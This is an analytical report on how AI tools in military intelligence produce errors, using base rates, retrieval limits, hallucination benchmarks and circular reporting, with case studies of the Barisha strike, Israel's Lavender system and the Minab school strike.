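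Rare meanings create the same base-rate problem as rare launchers, and people everywhere discuss money more often than grenade launchers. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 intercepted calls containing the word, suppose 990 callers mean a payment and ten mean the grip, and the model picks the right sense 95% of the time in either case. It would flag about 50 calls about money as calls about weapons, along with nine or ten that are about weapons. Only about one in six of the flagged calls that reach an analyst would be flagged correctly.

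The same officer described an error involving a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals", which was attached to several people's profiles. The system treated the students on it as potential militants, but it was an exam list with at least 1,000 names from one area of Gaza. He said it was the only incriminating item in those people's files, and that they could have been wrongly flagged if he had not noticed. The article does not explain why the system made this error. A correct translation of the title would not have prevented it, because the reader also had to know that "finals" meant school exams.

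The Israeli military replied that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any phone conversation translated from Arabic, and any intelligence used to identify a target. It also said that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy", and that they had often helped keep civilian casualties down. It declined to answer detailed questions about commercial AI products. The review rule is sensible, but in the payment case a reviewer missed the error at first. The officer also said he had seen targeting mistakes that relied on wrong translations from Arabic to Hebrew. Intercepted calls tied to a person's profile come with the time and the names and numbers of those on the line, but hearing the original audio or opening the translated transcript takes an extra step.

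This testimony comes from one anonymous officer, in an investigation that drew on six current and former members of the Israeli army. It establishes that such errors occur, but neither it nor the military's reply gives a rate. The volume of use also matters. Internal company data showed that by March 2024 the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen to nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 2023, with heavy use of transcription and translation tools. Microsoft declined to comment at the time. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* that in May 2025 the company acknowledged selling AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war, but said it had found no evidence to date that they had been used to target or harm people in Gaza.

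An earlier Israeli case involved no such reviewer. In 2017 a Palestinian man posted a picture of himself on Facebook beside a bulldozer at the West Bank settlement where he worked, with the Arabic for "good morning". Facebook's software translated this as "attack them" or "hurt them". Police knew that attackers had used bulldozers before, which made the false threat look credible. They arrested him and released him after a few hours, according to Euronews' *Erroneous translation of Palestinian man's Facebook post gets him arrested* (2017). Any Arabic speaker would have spotted the mistake. Translation software has improved a lot since then, but the later cases show that someone who knows the language still needs to check its output.

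### News, social media and other open sources

Analysts mainly use software on open sources to filter and summarise articles, or to turn each article into a structured record of who did what, where and when. The second task is called event extraction, and its errors are easy to overlook because a database row does not include the original wording. From the sentence "Residents denied yesterday that the 3rd Brigade had shelled the market", a poor system records a shelling by the 3rd Brigade, with today's date. It may also place the market in the wrong town when two towns share a name, or record one person as two because an Arabic name has been spelled in two ways.

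Even a perfect extraction can produce a false record if the article is false. Governments plant stories, and language models have made it easy to produce many versions of one story in many languages. Errors can also arise when the copying is honest. If 40 websites reprint an agency report of one explosion, a program that counts articles may show 40 explosions, or one explosion with 40 apparent confirmations. These false confirmations are most harmful when an analyst combines sources.

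Coverage is also uneven. A country with hundreds of news websites produces plenty of text, while a province whose people rely on radio and private messaging groups may produce almost none. A summary of "foreign media" therefore mostly reflects the places that publish a lot online. When the software finds no reports of troop movements in a province with little online text, the most likely reason may be that nobody wrote about them. An analyst used to a well-covered country could take the lack of reports as a sign that no troops had moved.

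### How a language model answers from documents

A language model cannot take in every document an agency holds, so developers usually combine it with a search tool, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The software cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives the model perhaps 20 of them along with the question. The model then writes an answer from those passages.

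Palantir documentation reviewed by CSIS describes two tools of this general kind in Maven Smart System. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload, and Maven Agent Studio supplies interactive assistants connected to the organisation's own information. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, the platform took in detections from another company's AI system and let users ask questions about them in ordinary language. In this setup, the language model's answer may hide the confidence scores of the underlying detections. Another tool, Maven Logic, lets users build and release functions powered by language models without writing code, so the number of functions to test can grow with the number of users.

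Many errors begin in the search. Suppose 35 reports mention a new checkpoint on a certain road, and an analyst asks how many reports mention it. If the software retrieves 20 passages, the model cannot count more than 20 reports, but its answer will still look exact. Language can also affect the search. If the software represents Tigrinya less well than English, a relevant Tigrinya report may rank below a vaguely related English one and never reach the model. The analyst then gets a fluent answer that leaves out information from one side of the border.

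The model can also make errors when it writes its answer. It may drop a qualification, so that "a villager heard there were tanks" becomes "there were tanks". It may attach a true statement to the wrong document or merge two battalions with similar names. If the passages do not contain the answer, it may invent a plausible one. Linking each sentence to its source helps a careful reader catch wrong attributions and invented claims, but it does not reveal relevant documents that the model never received. Finding those takes a second, independent search, which uses up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

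### The Marines in the Pacific

In early 2025, officers of the American 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit told reporters how they had used generative AI on a deployment to the Pacific that lasted much of 2024. DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific* quotes Major Victor Castro, a communications officer, who said the unit had used generative AI on classified and unclassified systems to summarise situation reports. Captain Kristin Enzenauer described a tool from Vannevar Labs that picked out all mentions of the unit in foreign media and summarised how they portrayed it. Her team presented the results to commanders about every two weeks.

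The two tasks differ in difficulty. Situation reports are the military's own documents, and an officer who doubts a summary can ask the people who wrote them. The media task involved foreign outlets and judgments of tone. "All mentions" is also a claim about recall, and testing it would have required someone to search the same media by hand and count what the tool missed. The officers reported no such test and no error rate. A mistake in a fortnightly summary of press coverage does little harm. The danger is that a unit grows used to the tool on this task and then uses it to assess, say, the intentions of a local militia.

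In the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research organisation, criticised sentiment scoring as "a highly subjective metric" that people would also struggle to assess from media alone. The Associated Press reports that Israel's military has described using AI to analyse the emotional tone of communications, and that experts have found the technique can miss slang, jargon and nuance. Testers also lack good ground truth for tone, because two fluent readers may disagree about whether an article is hostile or merely sarcastic.

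Khlaaf also argued that a human check is not always a meaningful safeguard, because nobody can sift the thousands of data points behind a model's conclusion. This argument is persuasive for an assistant that searches for patterns across thousands of detections. It is weaker for the Marines' press summary, because an officer who reads the language could check a sample of the articles against the summary. Nobody has reported whether the unit had such officers for every language the tool covered.

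Senior Marines were more enthusiastic. In December 2024, Lieutenant General Melvin Carter, the deputy commandant for information, urged commanders to advocate for generative AI in suitable uses and listed more accurate decisions among its potential benefits. General Eric Smith, the commandant, said his only concern was the security of communications links. Access has since widened well beyond one unit. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a military version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026 for work with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

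### How often models guess

Khlaaf described language models as "highly inaccurate". How far that is still true depends on the model and on what a tester counts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on business, law, health, science, software and the humanities, and a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

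hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore covers only the questions the model did not get right, and measures how often it guessed wrongly instead of declining to answer. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort shared the lowest rate, 4%.

A model can have a high hallucination rate and still give few wrong answers overall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, gets 79% of the questions right and has the best net score, 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), so it gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong. Those 12 are among the 21 that it does not get right, which implies a hallucination rate of more than half. A low rate may reflect only caution, since a model that declined every question would score 0% and be useless.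 In an earlier round in September, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model by current standards.

The models have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best net scores were slightly above zero. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

For intelligence work, the test is most relevant when the search finds nothing useful, because a model that readily guesses from memory may also fill a gap in the documents with a guess. It doesn't measure how faithfully a model summarises 20 reports it has. It also doesn't cover troop movements, and a wrong answer about company law is weak evidence of how a model will handle an intercepted call in Sudanese Arabic. An agency could also change the result by instructing the model to answer only from the documents or by choosing a different effort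 setting.

Developers' own figures can be much lower because they use different tests. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within hours. The same revision lowered the previous model's figure from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the available model's performance. A procurement officer who had already recorded the first figure would have had a rate about twice the revised one.

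### Few tests with analysts

Tests on real intelligence tasks would be more informative, but researchers have published few of them. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies of language models and related AI for open-source intelligence, cyber threats and investigations. More than 20 of them list invented content as a concern, but only one measured how often it occurs in a complete open-source intelligence system working on open-source data. That system, which used retrieval, had a rate of 4%, under conditions that the survey describes as favourable and impossible to reproduce. The lowest Artificial Analysis figures match this rate by coincidence, since they cover only questions that a model failed to answer correctly.

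The survey's own experts chose its material, and another team might have found a measurement they missed. Much of that material concerns hackers rather than armies, and agencies may have run better tests in secret. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The field has no shared benchmark, so nobody can compare one system with another. Human analysts have rarely evaluated the systems. Researchers have tested AI agents, which choose their own searches and tools, only in conditions where nobody was trying to deceive them. An enemy who knows that software reads the local press has a strong reason to plant misleading articles there.

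Two of the studies show how much the choice of test matters. One tested 25 language models and 30 human experts on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 91%, and the experts averaged 72%. The other had models work through the steps of an analyst's job, from sorting incoming reports to searching for context and writing an assessment. None of them described complex attackers or wrote reports to a standard that analysts would accept. A buyer who saw only the first result would have concluded that a language model could replace an analyst. Current models would probably do better on both tests.

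Palmieri and colleagues recommend that language models help to collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and support to decision-makers. This is reasonable given how little anyone has measured. But verification, the hardest part, is among the stages that the 74 studies examined least, so there is little evidence of how well analysts do it when a machine has written the first draft.

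## From separate detections to a judgment about a target

An analyst who has accepted a detection, read a transcript and checked a summary still has to decide what they mean together. A model can correctly detect a vehicle without being much help in deciding whether it is an enemy vehicle, and the analyst has to answer several other questions before making that judgment.

| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it |
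|---|---|
| Is something there? | A detection in a photograph or radar image |
| What is it? | Its shape, size and markings, or a view from another angle |
| Whose is it? | Where it came from, who has called the driver, which units are nearby |
| What is it doing? | Its movements over some hours and the behaviour of people around it |
| May the force attack it? | The status of the people inside, who else is close by, the laws of war |
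| Is it still there? | A fresh observation |

An analyst can use a vision model to answer the first question and part of the second, but a sharper camera helps very little with the rest. Suppose one truck in 50 on a road belongs to the enemy. Even if a detector identifies trucks perfectly, each truck it finds still has a 2% chance of being an enemy truck, and a radar image confirming that it is a truck doesn't change that chance. Errors also add up. An analyst who answers each of the six questions correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all six right only 74% of the time.

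### One report, then three

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the amount by which a report should change a judgment. It is easiest to use with odds. A 1% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 99, and the rule is then a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of receiving the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of receiving it if the claim is false

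For example, a building might have a 1% chance of being a command post before any reports arrive. Three reports then come in, each ten times as likely to arrive if the building is a command post as if it is not.

| Evidence | Odds | Chance of a command post |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One report | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| Two independent reports | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| Three independent reports | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

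If all three reports repeat one original, the second and third add no information and the chance stays at about 9%. On a map, both situations can appear as three marks on one building.

The analyst usually doesn't know whether the reports are independent or share an origin, and even a small doubt matters a great deal. Suppose a command post would generate such a report half the time and an ordinary building 5% of the time. Three independent sources would all be wrong about an ordinary building once in 8,000 cases, but a single false report copied twice would turn up once in 20. The next table shows the result for different prior chances that the three reports have one origin.

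| Chance that all three repeat one report | Chance of a command post |
|---|---|
| 0% | 91% |
| 1% | 68% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 100% | 9% |

An analyst who began 90% sure that the three sources were independent should therefore end up 24% sure. Finding out where the reports came from may be more useful than obtaining a fourth report.

Analysts can't put a model's confidence score directly into this calculation. Suppose testers found that detections scored 0.87 were right 87% of the time on a test set in which half the images contained a launcher. The starting odds were even, so the likelihood ratio is 87 ÷ 13, or about 6.7. In an area where one image in 100 contains a launcher, a detection with the same score has only about a 6% chance of being right, assuming the model works as well there as it did in the test.

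The absence of an expected feature is also evidence. If 80% of command posts have visible antennas and 10% of ordinary buildings do, a clear photograph without antennas has a likelihood ratio of 20 ÷ 90, which would reduce the 91% to 69%. A platform that marks what its models find does not mark missing antennas, so the analyst has to think to look for them and notice their absence.

### Circular reporting

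Intelligence services call it circular reporting when one piece of information reaches an analyst by several routes and so seems to be confirmed. For example, an informant tells his handler that a building is a command post. The handler's agency shares the report with an ally, which rewords it and sends it back a week later as its own. An official also mentions it to a local journalist, and a program that monitors the press collects the resulting article. The analyst now appears to have a human source, an allied service and an open source, but all three reports come from the same informant.

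Pieces of evidence can also share an error even when none was copied from another. Two models trained on the same labelled pictures will tend to mistake the same water tank for a truck. A drone that films a roadside for ten seconds may produce 300 detections of one object, which are closer to one independent observation than to 300. An enemy can build a decoy whose outline fools a camera and whose metal corners fool radar.

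Armed forces have long graded their sources to deal with some of this. Under the system common in NATO countries, a report carries a letter for the reliability of the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number for the credibility of the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the grader cannot judge. Grading the two separately is useful because a reliable source may pass on an improbable rumour. But a 1 requires confirmation by other sources, so circular reporting can raise a grade from 3 to 1 with no new information. A grade of B2 also doesn't record how often past B2 reports proved correct, so it is not a likelihood ratio.

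Software can make it harder to see that reports share a source. A platform typically imports each feed as separate records, and a phrase such as "according to an allied service" may be lost when a report is converted into a row with a place, a time and a label. A language model that summarises five documents may write "multiple sources report" when four of them cite the fifth. Analysts may also treat earlier judgments stored in the platform as new evidence. Once someone has labelled a building "suspected command post", an analyst may read a van parked outside as a staff car, and then count the staff car as support for the label.

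The remedy is to give every item an identifier for its original source, keep it through every copy and summary, and combine items with the same identifier before counting them. Secrecy makes this difficult because agencies disguise informants in reports to protect them, so an analyst may be unable to tell that two reports come from one person. The 179 data sources that Manson counted at Central Command may amount to far fewer independent ones.

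### The Barisha strike

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. American aircraft also hit a van a few hundred yards away, killing two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blowing off the right hand of their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

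Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, published with the monitoring group Airwars, that Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. He also argues that civilian deaths rose after the military adopted such tools. Maven's role in the strike is plausible, since the programme was in use at more than 60 sites by 2018, according to Lawfare's review of Manson's book. But the claim depends on Shabibi's account. The fullest examination of the strike, NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), draws on a redacted Pentagon report that NPR obtained through a lawsuit, and does not mention Maven.

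If Shabibi is right, the detection of a vehicle was correct. The dispute is about who was in it. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days later that militants unaffiliated with Islamic State had headed to the scene and that the van "displayed hostile intent". The Pentagon's June 2020 report gives the reasoning in more detail. At 11:26 pm, troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had just fought combatants. It turned towards the compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead, and drove on for 165 metres. At 11:27, an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of the van. The van kept moving, and the aircraft hit it.

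The Pentagon concluded that the men were a threat because they had ignored the warning. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. Failing to stop is evidence that the men were fighters only if fighters would fail to stop more often than civilians. If, say, 95% of fighters and 90% of farm labourers would fail to stop within three seconds, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06 to 1, which barely favours "fighter". Troops had also fired near the village earlier to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat said that he and his friends saw no such warning.

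The other evidence was no stronger. A pilot took secondary explosions from the burning van to mean that it carried weapons, and US forces fired again at the men as they fled. Investigators could not determine what had exploded, and the explosions could not have justified the first strike because they came after it. The military made a similar claim about secondary explosions after a 2021 drone strike in Afghanistan that killed civilians, and later admitted that it was wrong. A defence official had also said that, according to initial reports, the van fired on US helicopters, but another official said in a 2020 email that there had been no shooting from it.

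Central Command told NPR that it had ordered no formal investigation because it "deemed the civilian casualty allegations not credible". The Pentagon questioned the truthfulness of the survivor and the families, apparently without contacting any of them. One of its analysts had recommended a top-secret annex setting out the intelligence that the men were combatants, "if the existing intelligence so supports". Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it. An advocacy group has receipts showing that Barakat took olives to a press in the days before, which fits his story but does not establish what he was doing that night. The Pentagon later reopened the case, and Barakat told NPR (2024) that he had waited five years for someone to acknowledge a mistake. According to Shabibi, the military never released the results.

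Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian casualties, calls the case misidentification. On the public evidence that is the likelier explanation, but the Pentagon may hold intelligence it has not released. If Shabibi is right, Maven added an object to a commander's picture when he had about a minute to find out what it was. The software had answered only the easiest of the six questions, and people had too little time to answer the rest.

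### How Lavender scored people

In Gaza, by some officers' accounts, software went further and assessed whose side a person was on. Abraham (2024) described the system in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

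According to the officers, Lavender scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers trained it on data about known members. It learned which features those members shared and then checked for the same features in everyone else. A person with several of these features got a high score and became a potential target.

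Abraham takes his examples of features from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book explains how to build such a machine but does not name Lavender. The examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The commander wanted the data to be as varied as possible, including photographs, phone contacts, social media connections and battlefield information.

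The system's errors began with its training labels. A source who had worked with the data science team said the training data used "Hamas operative" loosely and included staff of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. A model that learns from rescue workers' phone records will give high scores to other people with similar communication patterns. Officers also said the system wrongly marked police, militants' relatives and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant.

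The number of targets depended on the threshold. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people, but a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the figure "changed all the time" with the definition of an operative. When the army used a broad definition, the list filled with civil defence staff and police. On days with few targets, he said, the army attacked at a lower threshold because superiors were demanding more. Lowering a threshold usually lowers precision, so the error rate would have been highest on the days when superiors pressed hardest for targets.

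### The sample behind the 10% error rate

The officers said Lavender was only an auxiliary tool at first. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked. They judged that Lavender had correctly linked 90% of them to Hamas, and the army then approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists. The reported 10% error rate comes from this check.

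In the terms used for image models, 90% is an estimate of precision. With a sample of 300 names, chance alone would move the result by only three or four points either way, so other weaknesses matter more. The estimate applies to the threshold in use that day, which the army later changed. The checkers tested for affiliation with Hamas, a wider group than its military wing, although Abraham treats the two as the same when he writes that a tenth of those marked were not in the military wing. If the checkers relied on the same phone records as the model, a phone linked to the wrong person would have caused the same error in both.

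Taken at face value, these figures mean that 10% of the 37,000 people marked, or 3,700, were marked by mistake. Many of those marked were never attacked, so this isn't a count of mistaken killings. It also leaves out everyone else who was in the house with them. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

### Twenty seconds

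According to the officers, after the approval nobody had to examine why Lavender had marked a junior militant or look at the raw intelligence. The only remaining check was whether the target was a man, because the military wings have no women. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, often just listening to a voice, and handled dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". In experiments on automation bias, people have accepted machine output too readily, but here the procedure itself required little more than acceptance.

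A separate program called Where's Daddy? tracked marked people through their phones and alerted officers when they reached home, where the air force then bombed them. The score, the location and the voice check could therefore all depend on one phone. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The contacts, groups and movements would then all describe the wrong person. A model can learn that certain features go together, but it cannot learn from data collected in calmer times how often phones change hands during a war. The voice check would not catch the mistake if a brother had the phone, because his voice is also male.

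Not all the officers regretted this. One argued that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior fighter, so the army has to accept a margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point is serious, because grieving soldiers also make errors and nobody has published their error rate. The argument about time is weaker, because 100 analysts working ten hours a day could have spent an hour checking each of the 37,000 names in about five weeks.

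The officers also disagreed about how long the practice lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came after about two weeks. Another said the list of people being tracked grew to tens of thousands some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. Sources said the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk by April 2024.

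### The Israeli military's account

In a statement to The Guardian, the Israeli military (IDF) described the system differently. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who might be one. It said the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said that its directives required analysts to verify each target independently, and that its procedures required a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each one. It rejected outright any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. Four days after the article appeared, IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information on alleged Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024).

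Part of the conflict may be between rules and practice, since a directive can require an independent check that officers complete in 20 seconds. But the denial that any such predictive system exists is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. Abraham obtained the footage and slides. The colonel described a tool that ranked people by their likeness to known militants, said "we rank the results and determine the threshold", and said it had found Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the military had built a system of this kind, but not of how officers used it after October 2023.

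Other investigators have also criticised Israel's tools. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Its author had earlier argued that the Gospel, a related system that marks buildings, had a more limited role in targeting, and wrote that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, drew on documents and more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. It may not be independent confirmation, because many of the sources are anonymous and a reader cannot tell whether some of the same officers spoke to both newsrooms.

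The same caution applies to the newest testimony. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) introduce a documentary of the same name, the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They report that in many cases the intended target was not in the house, whereas in 2024 Abraham wrote that this had happened on "several occasions". Some of the soldiers' testimony had already appeared in his earlier articles, so the film adds to the 2024 evidence but is not a fully separate check on it.

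### Beyond Gaza

Later reporting on Israeli AI targeting in Lebanon and Iran mostly concerns other or unnamed systems. In March 2026 officials described a new, classified AI platform that searches for clues to the lives and movements of Iran's leaders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its sources include recruited insiders and hacked street cameras, payment platforms and internet choke points. Since the officials called it new, it is presumably not Lavender, though it may use similar methods. ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield* reports that the military has deployed AI agents in classified systems to detect missile launchers and produce aerial intelligence in real time.

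Bulos's *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* examines how phone data can lead to a killing in Lebanon. Annahar's *When algorithms decide who dies* describes Israel's 2024 assassinations of leaders of Hezbollah and other groups as following the pattern reported in Gaza. The parallel is loose because Israel had reason to follow these prominent people individually, whereas Lavender was reportedly meant to find junior figures whom nobody had tracked.

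If an armed force used such a scoring system on another population, the 90% figure would not carry over. On the reported figures, Lavender correctly marked about 33,300 people and wrongly marked 3,700, or only about one in 600 of Gaza's other residents. If it kept that false-alarm rate and found the same share of militants in a population of the same size where they were a tenth as common, it would mark about 3,330 people correctly and 3,750 wrongly. More than half of its list would be mistakes.

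## Outdated records, data origins and data rights

A phone can change hands in a day, while a building's use changes more slowly and the change may not be visible from above. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US military records still described the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. A vision model that outlined the building perfectly would not have helped, because the error was in what people had recorded about it years earlier.

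### What a record has to include

Data governance is the set of rules on who may enter, change, check and use data. In intelligence work, its main purpose is to preserve provenance, the record of where an item came from, when someone collected it and what anyone has done to it since. The table uses an invented example to show what a record of one building should contain.

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
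|---|---|---|
| Source | One analyst's reading of a satellite image | Nobody can tell whether two records share an origin |
| Collection date | 3 May 2013 | An old image passes for a recent one |
| Last check against new evidence | 9 June 2016 | A neglected record looks like a maintained one |
| Later corrections | "North-west building now fenced off" | The old label survives in every copy |
| Permitted users | American and British staff | An ally gets too much, or nothing |
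| Permitted uses | Mapping, but no strike without a new image | A rough note becomes the basis for an attack |

Dates cause the most confusion because a record can have several. For example, a satellite may take an image on one day, an analyst may interpret it on another, a colleague may open the file years later, and a computer may copy it after that. Only the date of the image, and of any newer image that someone compared with it, shows how old the information is, but software often displays the date of the copy.

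Suppose an analyst outlines a naval compound in 2013 and labels it "naval facility". The database stores an identifier, the coordinates and that category. In 2026 a planning platform imports the record and stamps it with the time of import. The map icon, drawn from the coordinates and category, looks the same as the one for a radar station that someone checked yesterday. A planner filters the map for naval facilities, gets 40 icons and sends them to a tool that matches targets with weapons. The file may still contain the 2013 date, but none of these steps requires anyone to see it.

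Exact coordinates make the icon more convincing, but a location correct to within a metre is no evidence that the label is correct. If the label is wrong, a missile aimed at those coordinates will hit the wrong building.

Even a slow rate of change can make many old records wrong. If 2% of military buildings change their use each year, about 18% of labels will be wrong after ten years, or about 180 on a list of 1,000 targets. Few of those 180 buildings would be schools, but nothing on the list would identify them.

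### The school in Minab

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the IRGC base inside one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting that July. Newser, summarising the Washington Post, dates the wall to 2015 and a visible playground to 2017. An image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the schoolyard, according to 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Chinese summary of the CNN report.

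The US target records were not kept up to date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the database of potential targets. Each target has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and agencies and commands are responsible for the intelligence filed under it, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

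Published accounts disagree on what the entry called the building. The Los Angeles Times reported that it was listed as a naval facility, Bloomberg as an IRGC facility, and the Washington Post as a factory. The first two descriptions are compatible, since the base belonged to the IRGC's navy. The "factory" description may come from a different entry or a different stage of the process.

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays the Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. It also reports that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the entry.

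The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, some three years after the fence appeared. The planners' imagery therefore probably already showed the change, and it was the label that was outdated. Buying newer images would not have been enough, because someone also had to compare them with the older ones. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who did not do this would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

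Both MIDB and MARS also carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use, according to 袁. But Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets, and analysts had time to update only the highest-priority records, those on mobile targets such as missile launchers and aircraft that most directly threatened US forces. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, CNN's sources said. Two of those sources gave the reason as "expediency", according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

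Checking the launchers first was defensible, since their positions go out of date within hours and they can kill American troops. But it was a mistake to treat the remaining, unchecked targets as ready to be struck. Delaying a strike on a fixed building to get a new image would have been far easier than delaying one on a launcher.

The US military has a further, optional check called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it for Minab. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine's office (2026) wrote that the school had been on "lists of verified targets". If verification meant only rereading the same old entry, it would not have caught the error.

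The missiles struck on a Saturday morning, at the start of the Iranian working week. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had hit the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the neighbouring IRGC compound. This makes a stray missile unlikely. Video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base that day, and the United States is the only country in the conflict known to operate Tomahawks, according to Just Security.

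### How many people died

The published death tolls range from 156 to 182.

| Source of the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Amnesty International | 156, including more than 120 children |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children |
| Airwars, a monitoring group | At least 157, the vast majority children |
| Iranian authorities, to the New York Times | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) |

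The Airwars (2026) count is the easiest to examine because its researchers identified victims by name where they could and reconstructed family trees to link siblings and parents. It also records at least 95 wounded. Such a count can miss people, so it is best taken as a minimum. In March, AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reported that the agency could not reach the site to verify the toll.

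UN News (2026) reported in March that the fact-finding mission's chair had cited more than 168 people killed, while Iranian state media gave 168 as the number of children alone. These may be separate counts, or successive reports may have changed what a single count referred to.

### The unpublished investigation

US officials knew within days what had gone wrong. "It was obviously old info," one source told CNN. The first two stages of the standard damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated that the US was responsible. The third stage, in which DIA analysts usually review all the imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced it, and that the failures went back years. Another source said the investigation and the third stage could have run at the same time.

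Central Command received the investigating officer's findings in April. Its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but the military has not formally accepted responsibility. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. Common Dreams also covered the plan in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The report was still unpublished on 23 October, and no later release is known.

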